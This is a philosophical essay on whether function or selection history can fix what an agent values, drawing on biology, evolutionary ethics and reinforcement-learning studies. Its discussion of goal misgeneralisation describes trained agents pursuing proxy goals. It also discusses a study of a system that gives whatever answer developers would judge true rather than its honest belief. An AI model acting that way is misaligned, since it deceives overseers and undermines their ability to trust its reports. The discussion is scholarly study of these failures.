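The frog's detector is one example of the descriptive problem, since selection favoured it for catching flies, food and small dark things all at once. On a more radical version of the problem, identifying any function already requires interpretation. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1990) discusses interpreting people alongside interpreting texts. Millikan describes him as holding that we also interpret natural designs, by treating them as the work of a reasoner, and that this always leaves some freedom in how we read them. If so, the observer already needs charity to identify the functions that were supposed to constrain charity.

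Millikan replies that this confuses the history of selection with our evidence for it. A trait's ancestors survived for some reasons and not others, even if no evidence of those reasons remains. She also explains why the freedom we have in interpreting people doesn't carry over to nature. An interpreter can change both the beliefs and the desires they attribute to a person so that the changes cancel out. But nothing in natural selection plays the part of a belief, so no such compensating change is possible.

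This is a good reply to the sceptic. We can reverse Ana's reward function and keep her behaviour the same if we also reverse her planner, but no similar change to our account of the heart's history would let us say that hearts are for stopping the blood. Millikan accepts that some unclarity remains. The peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting mates, and a sense organ under two such pressures might carry an ambiguous message. But a biologist who can't decide between two functions has still ruled out many others.

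### Why should the function be the standard?

Suppose biologists agree that the function of Ana's taste for sugar is to get her energy. The friend can still ask why she should judge Ana's choices by that function. If the answer is that Ana cares about having energy, it relies on the values the friend is trying to discover. If the answer is that energy is good for Ana, the friend needs a reason to rank energy above or below the other things that are good for her. If the answer is that evolution made Ana this way, it only repeats the fact the friend asked about.

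These answers have to stop somewhere, perhaps at a definition. On Lewis's theory, for instance, common sense defines what a desire is, so nobody needs a further reason to use its standard. Ending there isn't unusual or disreputable. But a definition of desire that favours some compatible pairs over others is itself a normative assumption, so the friend still needs such an assumption.

A tool's maker sets the standard for it, which makes tools seem like an easier case, but that standard comes from her values, and she is an agent with a policy of her own. Suppose Ana builds a cake tin with a timer that unlocks it for ten minutes every evening. If the tin is meant to limit her to one slice, she probably wishes she ate less cake. If it is meant to keep her flatmates out until she gets home, she probably loves cake. Dennett begins his essay with a remark by the critics Wimsatt and Beardsley that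 we infer a maker's intention only because the thing she made works. Ana's tin works equally well for either purpose, so we can't tell which one she had in mind without knowing what she wanted.

The friend could ask Ana, and her answer would be better evidence than the tin. But Ana's answer is also part of her policy. To trust it, the friend has to assume that people know why they build things and report it honestly, much as inverse reward design assumes that designers write down roughly what they want.

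A tool's purpose can also change while the tool stays the same. In one example, a drinks machine built to accept American quarters ends up in Panama, where it accepts a local coin that it can't distinguish from a quarter. If the Panamanian owner chose it for that job, accepting an American quarter is now a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. To know what counts as a mistake, we have to know what the current owner wants. We can't avoid such questions by tracing purposes back from the owner to the engineer and beyond, because that chain ends in natural selection, which has no values.

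### Is a claim about function already a value judgement?

So far the sceptic has accepted that E contains no values. The philosopher Anthony Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, argues that it does. On Nguyen's view, a part of a living thing has the function of doing something only if doing it is, in itself, good for that living thing. Pumping blood is good for us and thumping is not, which explains why only pumping is the heart's function. It also explains why a weak immune system isn't *for* letting infections in, even if it regularly does so. Nguyen's main argument runs as follows:

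1. It is a biological fact that some parts of organisms have functions.
2. If all scientific facts are free of values, no biological fact attributes an evaluative property to anything.
3. Having a biological function is an evaluative property.
4. So not all scientific facts are free of values.

If this is right, anyone who reports the function of Ana's appetite has already made a claim about what is good for her. The sceptic could then object that the supposedly neutral evidence includes a value claim.

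That doesn't make the inference circular, though. The goods Nguyen has in mind are interests of the kind that plants have, and a gardener can find out that water is good for a fern without knowing what ferns prefer. A more serious difficulty is that these goods, like those on Hursthouse's list, have no weights attached. Nguyen considers a man under torture who has no hope of escape and might be better off dead, but whose heart is still for pumping blood. Nguyen explains that a function has to be good only *pro tanto*, meaning in one respect, so other considerations can outweigh it. By the same reasoning, if Ana's appetite is for getting energy, then energy is good for her in one respect, but the friend can't infer from this how that good compares with the harm to her health.

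A defender of the selected effects account can reject the third premise, since on that account a claim about function is only a claim about history. A trait's function usually benefits the animal that has it because traits that help animals survive tend to spread. This explains most of Nguyen's examples without including value in the definition of function.

Nguyen answers with a case that chemists may one day make real. A scientist assembles a living cell, called Steve, from non-living molecules. She has confused two kinds of component, so she intends the part that runs Steve's metabolism to store information instead. Neither natural selection nor her intentions could give this part the function of running the metabolism. Nguyen thinks it plainly has that function anyway, since Steve would die without it. A defender of selected effects could reply, as others have about Swampman, that we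 shouldn't rely on our intuitions about a creature with no history. That reply is harder to defend here, because a cell built in a laboratory is a more realistic case than a man made by lightning.

But Nguyen's own view has an awkward consequence. Some animals breed only once, and their adrenal glands produce lethal amounts of stress hormones while they mate. Nguyen says this is good for the animal in one respect, because it helps it reproduce. If whatever helps an animal reproduce counts as good for it, then "good" adds little to what biologists already mean by fitness, and Ana may reasonably not care about it.

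Nguyen also says that people who want functions without values could replace the ordinary notion of function with a value-free one, but this would make many ordinary beliefs about functions false. Ana's friend can accept that, since she needs facts that she can establish without knowing anyone's values and doesn't mind what they are called. But the more values she removes from E, the more B has to supply. A bare history of which ancestors left descendants gives her no reason to prefer one value of k to another.

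### Why moving the assumption can be progress

Moving an assumption can be worthwhile if it is simpler or easier to defend in its new place. Armstrong points out that a normative assumption may be far simpler than the reward function it picks out. He imagines a rule that reads an agent's code and looks for a *scorer*, which takes the agent's history so far and returns a number, and a *chooser*, which takes the scorer and the history and returns an action. If the rule can confirm that the agent always acts by running the chooser on the scorer, it returns the scorer as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it returns zero.

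This rule might take a few lines even if the scorer took millions. It is also a bridge assumption about function, in the causal-role sense, because it identifies the reward function by the job a component does, without referring to cake, money or any other particular goal.

No program can check every possible agent this way, and Armstrong says the rule would return zero for a human brain. He hopes to find a longer rule for humans, and sees no reason in advance that it must be as complex as human values. The current rule also accepts an agent whose chooser picks the action with the *lowest* score, so it would return the opposite of what that agent seems to want. An extra line requiring the chooser to favour high scores would deal with simple cases. Still, this approach is more promising than having to write out the right reward function by hand, which was Armstrong's earlier worry.

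An example with invented numbers illustrates how much an observer could gain. Suppose that Ana's behaviour leaves 1,024 reward functions, all equally likely. Choosing one takes 10 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the list. Now suppose that a functional fact, read through a particular theory of function, leaves only 8 candidates, so that choosing one takes 3 bits. If there are four such theories, choosing a theory takes another 2 bits. The undetermined part has fallen from 10 bits to 5, and the four theories together leave at most 32 of the original 1,024 candidates.

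The gain is larger if the same theory applies to everyone, because the observer has to choose it only once. For 100 people, behaviour alone would leave 1,000 bits open. Adding the functional facts would reduce this to 302 bits, 2 for the theory and 3 for each person.

But if there were 128 theories to choose from, each leaving a different 8 candidates, none of the 1,024 would be ruled out. The theorem about bridges always gives this result because it allows every possible bridge. Narrowing the candidates depends on having good reasons to consider only a few theories, and those reasons will include judgements about what wanting is. Even then, the friend may not learn what she most needs to know, because Ana could prefer cake on 16 of the 32 remaining reward functions and fruit on the other 16.

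### Does simplicity help after all?

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity can't single out the right pair of planner and reward function when a pair only has to produce the agent's policy. An observer with functional facts could look for the simplest account that also generates the agent's inner structure and her history. We can reason about whether simplicity would then do better, but the answer below is not a published result.

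If we add the line "her reward function is 0" to the shortest program that generates Ana's policy, her brain and her ancestry, the program grows by only a few symbols and still generates everything it should. Facts about her brain and ancestry therefore do not by themselves exclude the zero reward. To exclude such additions, the observer has to require that deleting the reward function would change the program's output. The zero reward fails this requirement, and the reward for compliance very probably does too, because the program would have to work out what Ana's policy prescribes before it could reward her for following it, and it is unlikely that any part of her brain does this.

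The reversed pair is harder to exclude. Suppose that a signal in Ana's brain rises when she tastes sugar, and that the rest of her brain acts to raise it. We could say that the signal measures how much she is getting of what she wants, and that she pursues it. We could also say that the signal measures how much she is getting of what she wants to avoid, and that her planning is reversed, so she pursues it anyway. Both descriptions fit the same brain cells and the same evolutionary history.

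One critic of Armstrong and Mindermann objected that a similar argument would make simplicity useless in physics, where it plainly isn't. A physicist can also put two minus signs that cancel out into a law of nature, but she doesn't need to choose between the two versions because they agree about everything that could ever happen. Ana's friend does need to choose, because she should bring Ana cake if one description is right and keep it away from her if the other is. The friend could use Papineau's theory to rule out the second description, but that would be a bridge assumption, though a short and plausible one.

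Requiring the reward function to explain some of Ana's behaviour also assumes that the simplest account of her contains a reward function. That account may instead contain dozens of parts that don't divide neatly into wants and planning, such as a response to sweetness, a habit formed over years of desserts and a concern for her health that fades when she is tired. Simplicity might help an observer identify all these parts and establish that the response to sweetness contributes exactly 3. The observer would still have to decide what share of that 3 belongs to Ana's values, and k could be anything from 0 to 1.

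## Does a known selection history single out one goal?

Nobody has a full record of what Ana's ancestors ate or how many children they raised, so it is hard to say which goal selection gave her, and harder to say how much of that goal is among her values. Researchers who train artificial agents have such records. They choose the reward, can log every situation the agent meets, and can rerun the training with one thing changed. If a selection history can ever single out one goal, it should do so here.

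### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns a reward only for touching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise a route. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

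This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. Raw scores can hide it, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit a coin that lies in its way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of training, in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

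We can't tell from the training record which goal the rewards favoured. Let R be a reward of 10 for touching the coin and R′ a reward of 10 for reaching the end. In every training level the agent did both at the same moment, so R and R′ would have been given on the same steps, and every adjustment to the network would have been the same. The designers had R in mind, but their intention could affect the network only through the rewards. The case is like the frog's detector, except that here the uncertainty isn't due to gaps in the fossil record.

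A third possible goal was the wall behind the coin. The agent was trained with an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave high estimates near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible, and its highest estimates came when the agent was touching the wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The same training history had given the actor and the critic different goals, neither of which was the coin.

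### What the learner adds

In another of their experiments, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When later offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency. Their agents learned to reach objects such as red crosses, and when they met new objects, shape usually mattered more than colour. In both experiments the history was equally compatible with wanting the colour and wanting the shape, so something about the learners or the images decided which one the agents pursued.

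Brown and Young set out to measure that contribution. They trained 108 agents on one goal object or on two in succession, then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose from, most of them new to it. The choices were consistent enough that one score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, although training had never rewarded consistency across such pairs.

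They then tried to predict the scores from the training history. In a simplified version of their model, each feature of an object has a salience s, and training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal as a whole reaches some fixed value V. Each feature gains

(V − present value of the goal) × s² / (sum of s² over the goal's features).

Suppose that V is 5 and that s² is 4 for every shape and 1 for every colour. Training on a red cross makes the agent value crosses at 4 and red at 1. If the same agent then trains on a black cross, crosses already supply 4 of the 5, so training adds only 1, with 0.8 going to crosses and 0.2 to black. Black would have received 1 if the agent had started with black crosses. After both rounds of training, the red cross is worth 5.8 and the black cross 5, so the agent should prefer its old goal to the one it learned last. Brown and Young observed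 both early goals that persist and early goals that interfere with later ones.

The full model used 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents, and a version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a little of the variation. The experiment used small mazes, one kind of network and one training run per agent, but it suggests that a selection history can predict an agent's goals quite well once we know how that kind of learner generalises. Brown and Young learned this by watching many similar agents in new mazes. To do the same for Ana, we would need creatures with her kind of brain whose goals we could already infer from their choices, and how to make that inference is the problem we started with.

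### Making the candidates come apart

The obvious remedy is to vary the training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough to make agents go for coins anywhere.

Later work shows that a little variation isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. They varied the share of levels in which the cheese was somewhere else. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10 per cent. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in a second environment, but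 only about 1 per cent in a third.

Rare exceptions may not change what the mouse learns. If returns range from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly in ordinary levels and loses at most 1 in each exception. Its average loss is therefore at most α, the fraction of levels that are exceptions. Real training stops at a nearly optimal policy, say one within ε of the best return. If ε is 0.02 and α is 0.01, a mouse with no interest in cheese can count as fully trained.

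Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore recommend training on regret, the shortfall from the best possible return in a level. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent learns to minimise this worst-case regret. A policy that was optimal in every level would have no regret, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum is therefore within ε of optimal in every level, however rare. In practice, the adversary has to find the levels with the largest regret and estimate the best return in them. At α = 1 per cent, the regret-based methods all produced mice that went for the cheese when it was moved from the corner, and ordinary training did not. But in a harder game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor.

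Varying the levels can separate two goals only if pursuing them earns different rewards, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that rewards in the unusual levels reliably track the true goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study a case where that assumption fails. A system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements, and its developers want it to give its own best guess even about things they can't check, such as whether the sun was shining. An honest system does so, but another system could give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both earn full marks as long as the developers judge correctly during training. The developers can't separate these systems the way moving a coin separates two goals, because they can't reward a system for being right about something they can't check. Friedl and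 colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

### Looking inside

If the selection history fits several goals, we might inspect the agent itself, which is easy when its policy is simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests. The researchers could tell from the tree alone that the agent would fail if the position of the goal or the lava changed, and trials confirmed this. They then trained on randomised levels and got a tree without this fault.

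Most trained networks are much harder to interpret. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of mazes. They gave it about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the corner and cheese somewhere else. It reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them, so neither "wants the corner" nor "wants the cheese" describes it well.

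About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels out of 128 whose activity marked where the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced the activity in them with activity recorded in a different maze. The swap changed the network's most likely move at the decision point in 40 per cent of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 values at that stage, in one channel, often sent the mouse towards the matching spot while it ignored the real cheese. Moving the cheese itself still steered the mouse better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track cheese too.

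*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reaches a more sceptical conclusion, that networks don't directly encode goals and that very different weights can serve the same goal. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and a second program tried to work out from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is evidence against reading goals directly from the weights. It counts less against the method of Mini and colleagues, who ran the network in situations they understood, changed its activity and observed the effects. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a related approach to language models. It extracts an agent's internal map and plans and judges its moves by those, so a wrong turn caused by a wrong map needn't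 count as evidence of a strange goal.

### What a honeybee is built to maximise

Biologists can't rerun evolution, but they can ask which goal an animal's behaviour is well designed to achieve, then test the answer by changing the animal's circumstances. Kacelnik did this in 1984 with starlings carrying food to their chicks. He found that the goal of maximising the rate of energy delivery to the nest predicted the size of the parents' loads well. A year later, honeybees' behaviour seemed to fit a different goal.

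A honeybee carries nectar home in its crop, a pouch in its body, and it often leaves while the crop is partly empty and the flowers are still full. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, compared two quantities that bees might maximise. If G is the energy in the nectar collected on a trip, C the energy the bee spends and T the time the trip takes, these are

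rate = (G − C) / T and efficiency = (G − C) / C.

A loaded bee burns more energy in flight, by about 1 per cent for each extra milligram, so both quantities can favour going home early. But efficiency favours it much more strongly. For a bee that has to fly for 20 seconds between flowers, their model gives these values:

| Flowers visited before going home | Net energy per second (joules) | Net energy per joule spent (joules) |
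|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.20 | 9.9 |
| 55 (a full crop) | 0.25 | 8.7 |

A bee that maximised rate should therefore fill its crop, while one that maximised efficiency should leave after 19 flowers. To test this, Schmid-Hempel and colleagues trained twelve marked bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive, and refilled each flower after every visit. They used a sliding cover to vary the average flight time between flowers from about 4 to 50 seconds. The loads the bees took home did not differ significantly from the efficiency model's predictions, whereas the rate model predicted much larger loads. The efficiency model fitted less closely when flights between flowers were long, but it still fitted better than the rate model when the researchers doubled or halved their figures for the bees' energy use.

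Schmid-Hempel and colleagues explain why a bee might save energy even though she brings home less nectar per hour. Earlier research suggested that a worker can do only a limited amount of flying before her flight metabolism deteriorates. If she has a fixed amount of energy to use over her life, the total she delivers is that amount times her efficiency, and on the figures in the table she delivers about 14 per cent more by leaving after 19 flowers than by filling her crop. If her time is fixed instead, the total is her time multiplied by her rate, and she delivers about 23 per cent more by filling her crop. So efficiency and rate could both serve the further goal of bringing the hive as much as possible in a lifetime, and an observer needs to know whether the bee reaches the limit on her time or her flying first.

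The comparison between the models also depends on what counts as part of a trip. If the time a bee spends in the hive is left out, the rate model's predictions come closer to the observed loads, though the efficiency model still fits better. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues include that time because a forager in the hive is mostly unloading, signalling where the food is and getting ready to leave again.

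Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986), in *Central-place foraging in honey bees*, extended the analysis to travel time. Higginson and Gilbert (2004) report that later researchers usually assumed that bees maximise efficiency, while typically regarding rate as important too. But *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that bees with the same weight of nectar in their crops burned more energy when the food source was more rewarding, so the weight they carry may not determine their costs. If so, the efficiency model predicted the right loads from a mistaken assumption. The biologist Josué Núñez had suggested another explanation in 1982, that bees go home early to exchange information about other sources of food.

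Even if the efficiency model is right, it describes what a bee's behaviour achieves. The bee might be following a simple rule about when to stop, without representing joules gained per joule spent.

### Did selection aim at fitness?

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people, whom evolution selected for genetic fitness but who tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Some people who worry about AI argue more broadly that, since selection for one thing produced creatures that want other things, training a system for some purpose may not make it pursue that purpose.

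Critics reply that selection targets traits, not fitness, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 pale ones and 100 dark ones. He lets all the pale ones breed but only half the dark ones, and each moth that breeds leaves two offspring. The pale moths then have an average fitness of 2 and the dark ones 1. If he had liked dark moths, the figures would have been reversed. The fitter moths spread in both cases, but it would be strange to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness.

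Defenders answer that the breeder's choice of colour creates the differences in fitness, but in nature no one chooses a colour first. In industrial England, soot blackened the places where moths rested, birds caught more of the pale ones, and dark moths spread until cleaner air reversed the change. Survival and reproduction explain both shifts, whereas selection "for darkness" explains only the first. That seems right about why selection changes direction, but it doesn't settle what moths or people came to want.

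The two sides also disagree about how far people have departed from what selection favoured. The critics point out that people have separate desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, and many desires unrelated to children. Foragers limited family size long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide, because small children were hard to carry and feed. So people who put other things ahead of a large family may be doing what people have always done. The defenders reply that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, since the mother has already been through a dangerous pregnancy. They add that a man today could have hundreds of children through sperm banks with almost no effort or expense, yet hardly anyone tries. The critics respond that selection could not have favoured a desire to use sperm banks, because they did not exist when human desires evolved.

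The sperm bank, like a level with the coin moved, separates goals that usually go together. It offers descendants without sex, family life or anyone to look after, and most men don't donate. Like the man who used a condom, they evidently aren't pursuing fitness for its own sake, but their choice doesn't show which of the other things they want most. The critics themselves say that people weigh their inherited desires in a complicated way that depends on culture and circumstances. If so, Ana's history might show that she wants sweetness, company and a long life without showing how she ranks them.

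One could also describe the artificial agents in the critics' way. Training rewarded a mouse for running to the top right corner and it kept running there, so on this description nothing has gone wrong. But in every rewarded run, the mouse was also running towards cheese. "Do what training reinforced" could therefore mean running to the corner or running to the cheese, and the network that Mini and colleagues studied did some of each.

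### Sweetness without energy

We would look for foods that gave Ana's ancestors sweetness without energy, or energy without sweetness, to find out which of the two selection made her desire. Fatty meat, for example, is rich in energy but not sweet. People who ignored it would have done badly, so a desire for sweetness can't have been their only guide to food. But a separate taste for fat would have solved that problem as well as a general desire for energy. Sweet things with no energy were presumably rare. If 1 in 100 of the sweet things people found had no energy, someone who wanted only sweetness would have wasted her effort about 1 time in 100. Selection can act on smaller disadvantages than that, given enough generations, but a better alternative may never have arisen.

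Researchers might find that Ana's brain responds to the taste of food, or to the energy that reaches her blood later. Either result would rule out some candidate goals that her ancestry leaves open.

A known selection history would not tell us which of Ana's responses are mistakes. Mini and colleagues found that their network was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for how far the mouse would have to walk. Perhaps the network values cheese more when it is near, or perhaps it values cheese equally everywhere and the corner easily distracts it. The same two explanations were available for Ana when the cake was in the drawer. Researchers have the network's training record and can inspect every parameter, yet both explanations still fit. They call its trips to the corner mistakes because the designers wanted it to find the cheese. Nobody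 designed Ana, so her friend can't appeal to a designer's intention.

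## Which counts when function and considered wishes conflict?

Nobody designed Ana, but she has intentions of her own and can think about whether she wants to keep eating cake every evening. A person's considered wishes are the wants she would keep after thinking them over, knowing the relevant facts. Even if biologists knew what each of Ana's appetites evolved to do, her friend would still have to choose between an appetite's function and Ana's considered wishes whenever the two conflicted.

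### Adoption and hostility

People cherish some wants that no longer do what selection favoured them for. People evolved to want sex because it produced offspring, but couples who use contraception enjoy it without having children. Parental tenderness presumably spread because it helped people's own children to survive, yet few people who adopt an unrelated child would accept that their tenderness towards that child is a mistake.

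Other dispositions still work much as they did for our ancestors, but people reject them. A man may notice that he enjoys dominating his colleagues and wish he didn't. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street discusses the deep human tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. It probably spread because it directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. Many people who have this tendency reject it on reflection.

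The evolutionary, flourishing and mixed views handle these cases differently:

| Case | Evolutionary view | Flourishing view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with contraception | The want is a value, but it misfires | Good for enjoyment, not for continuing the species | She wants sex and doesn't want a child |
| Sweet food | Both a value and a fault | Good for enjoyment, bad for health | Depends on what the interpreter finds sensible |
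| Adopting an unrelated child | The want is a value, but it misfires | Good for enjoyment and for the group | She wants the child to do well |
| Dominating others | A value that still works | A defect if it harms the group | A want if he stands by it, perhaps a failing if he doesn't |
| Hostility to outsiders | A value, unless conditions have changed too much | Not clearly a defect if it helps his own group | As for dominance, but the interpreter will hesitate to attribute it |

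If error means mismatch, the evolutionary view wrongly implies that the adoptive parents are in error and that a bully whose bullying still wins him status and children is not. The flourishing view does better with adoption, but Hursthouse's standard refers to the good functioning of an animal's own group, which hostility to outsiders may serve. Wakefield requires a disorder to be harmful as well as a dysfunction. On that definition the adoptive parents would not have a disorder, but the hostility would not count as one either, because no mechanism has failed.

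Of the three views, only the mixed view gives direct weight to what people think of their own wants. If a man avoids foreigners and is ashamed of it, an interpreter has to account for his shame, and a charitable one will tend to count the hostility as a failing. But charity can make people seem nicer than they are. If the man has thought about his hostility and stands by it, an interpreter who looks for the desires he ought to have will be slow to accept that he really wants to avoid foreigners.

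### What the evolutionary proposal does about sugar

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley expects AI systems that set out to learn human values to raise this problem themselves. He imagines them asking what to do about people's love of sugar and fat, which gives many of them diabetes and heart disease. They suggest four options:

- respect the wants people have, even if people eat themselves to death;
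- go by the wants people would have if they had evolved to suit their present surroundings;
- find a compromise between these;
- develop better versions of Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite, so that people's behaviour fits their surroundings.

The first two would give different values of k, the share of Ana's taste for sugar that counts as something she values. If we respect the taste as it is, k is 1. If we count only what selection would favour in a world of cheap sugar, k is a third, on the figures used earlier. The drug would change what Ana does without settling what she values. If k is 1, it might take away something she cares about.

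Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary psychology "doesn't really answer this question". He says the theory predicts best where a population has reached an equilibrium, and human motives haven't adapted to the modern world. So he looks at how societies handle the problem. When little is at stake, they let people do as they like. As the stakes rise, they nag, print warning labels and shame people. He thinks most people want this, because they like sugar but don't want to die. For serious mismatches with no easy fix, he would have AI systems discuss with people what those people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

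That is very close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which the proposal was meant to replace. Dearnaley had objected that Yudkowsky's extrapolation process is loosely defined, and that it is hard to be sure it would converge on a single answer. He now relies on a limited version of the same process, run only "a certain distance". When a commenter pointed out that this looked like a continuation of Yudkowsky's idea rather than an alternative, he agreed that his title had oversimplified.

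### Does reflection count because it evolved?

Dearnaley denies that this abandons evolutionary psychology, arguing that the readiness to reflect on our values and change them is itself a human adaptation. He compares it to the fear of snakes. People aren't born afraid of snakes, he says, but they recognise them as a category and learn very quickly from others which species to fear. Reflection likewise lets people adjust the values evolution started them with.

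This still leaves function some role. An evolved mechanism can have a function even though evolution didn't fix its output, as with the chameleon's skin. A functional account could therefore hold that Ana values whatever her capacity for reflection leads her to settle on.

If reflection has authority because of its adaptive function, we should judge its results by that function too. Suppose reflection spread because people who could overrule a harmful impulse left more descendants. A couple then think carefully about their lives and decide to have no children. Judged by fitness, their reflection has failed, so an observer who based its authority on its function would have to discount their decision. If the decision still has authority, as most people would say it does, reflection must get its authority from something other than its function.

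Selection presumably also gave people cravings, grudges and skill at making excuses. If these are adaptations too, evolutionary theory gives no reason to rank reflection above them. Dearnaley ranks it higher because he thinks that is what sensible people do, which is a normative assumption, though a good one. On balance, his appeal to considered wishes is no longer an argument from function, although evolution may explain why people can reflect.

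Dearnaley's disagreement with a reader about concern for machines supports this reading. He argues that giving moral weight to AI systems is maladaptive, because such concern evolved among creatures that could form alliances, and a system people build is not one of them. He compares it to trying to drink from a mirage. The reader answered that a sentient being's suffering matters, "full stop", and that they would not want to turn this conviction off, even if evolution made it a category error. They suggested storing any sentient AI systems, switched off, until people had the resources to look after them properly.

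Dearnaley does not object to that if it can be done safely. His main worry is that giving rights to very capable systems could lead to human extinction, and he presents this as practical advice for people who don't want everyone to die. So another considered wish, the wish to avoid extinction, counts against concern for these systems. If readers know that this concern misfires and still hold it, the misfiring gives them no further reason to give it up.

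### Can an evolved value be too dangerous to copy?

The commenter who pointed out that human values conflict also objected that some would be unsafe in a machine. People want to survive, but they also want power and high rank. An AI system with values copied from humans could still kill you.

Dearnaley agreed that some human motives are dangerous in a machine, and used survival to show how to separate the safe part of a motive from the unsafe part. Most people would endorse a right not to be killed for all humans, and especially for themselves. Dearnaley argued that an AI system should adopt the general right but drop the special concern for itself, because it is neither human nor alive.

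Removing the reference to oneself turns "I want to survive" into a goal that a system can pursue on everyone's behalf, because everybody can survive at once. This doesn't work for "I want to be on top", because being on top means being above somebody else. Dearnaley can point to other adaptations that restrain ambition, such as the sense of fairness. But if the desire to dominate and the sense of fairness are both adaptations, the fact that they evolved can't be the reason to prefer fairness. People's considered wishes might provide a reason, but not for someone who has thought about it and would still rather dominate.

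### Street's dilemma

Street gives a reason to doubt that a value gains any authority from its evolutionary origin. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good, or are reasons to act, independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

She starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Across cultures, people tend to judge that their own survival matters, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return a favour. Creatures that judged the opposite would have left few descendants. The influence was mostly indirect. Selection acted on inherited tendencies to feel that something is called for, and these tendencies shaped the judgements people later learned to put into words. If we had evolved like lions, males might often have felt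 that killing young that weren't their own was called for.

A realist then has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value:

1. The realist may say that there is no relation. In that case, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could arrive only by an extraordinary coincidence, so most of our judgements about value are probably wrong.
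2. The realist may say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths. That is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks it loses to a simpler one, which is that these judgements helped our ancestors because they prompted useful behaviour, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The simpler hypothesis needs no independent truths. It also explains why people are inclined to treat outsiders worse, which the realist can't explain as a perception of the truth if outsiders matter just as much.

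The obvious objection to the first option is that reflection can correct our values. Street replies that when people reflect on their values, they assess some of them using others, so if selection has distorted all of them, reflection is like sorting contaminated materials "with contaminated tools".

Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what creatures value. On one such view, Ana has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she had one after making her judgements consistent with each other and with the facts. People can still be wrong about value on this view. A man who thinks he should treat outsiders worse is mistaken if he would give up that judgement after doing the same.

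One reply to arguments of this kind denies that evolutionary and social causes fully explain our moral beliefs. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares these beliefs to mathematical ones. If people sometimes believe something because they recognise a good reason for it, an account that leaves out the reason is incomplete. Street would ask how people gained the ability to recognise such reasons. She thinks the ability is too specialised to be an accidental by-product of something unrelated, so the same two options apply to it.

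Street's argument also threatens the version of the flourishing view on which facts about human beings can make a long life good for Ana even if she would not want one after learning everything relevant. We have to work out which facts about human beings determine what is good for them, and Street argues that we can do this only by relying on value judgements that natural selection has already shaped.

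### What a person values and what is valuable

Street's dilemma is a sweeping example of an evolutionary debunking argument. Kahane (2011) gives the general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. The premises are that evolution explains why we hold some belief about value and that evolution doesn't track the truth about value. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, though it may still be true.

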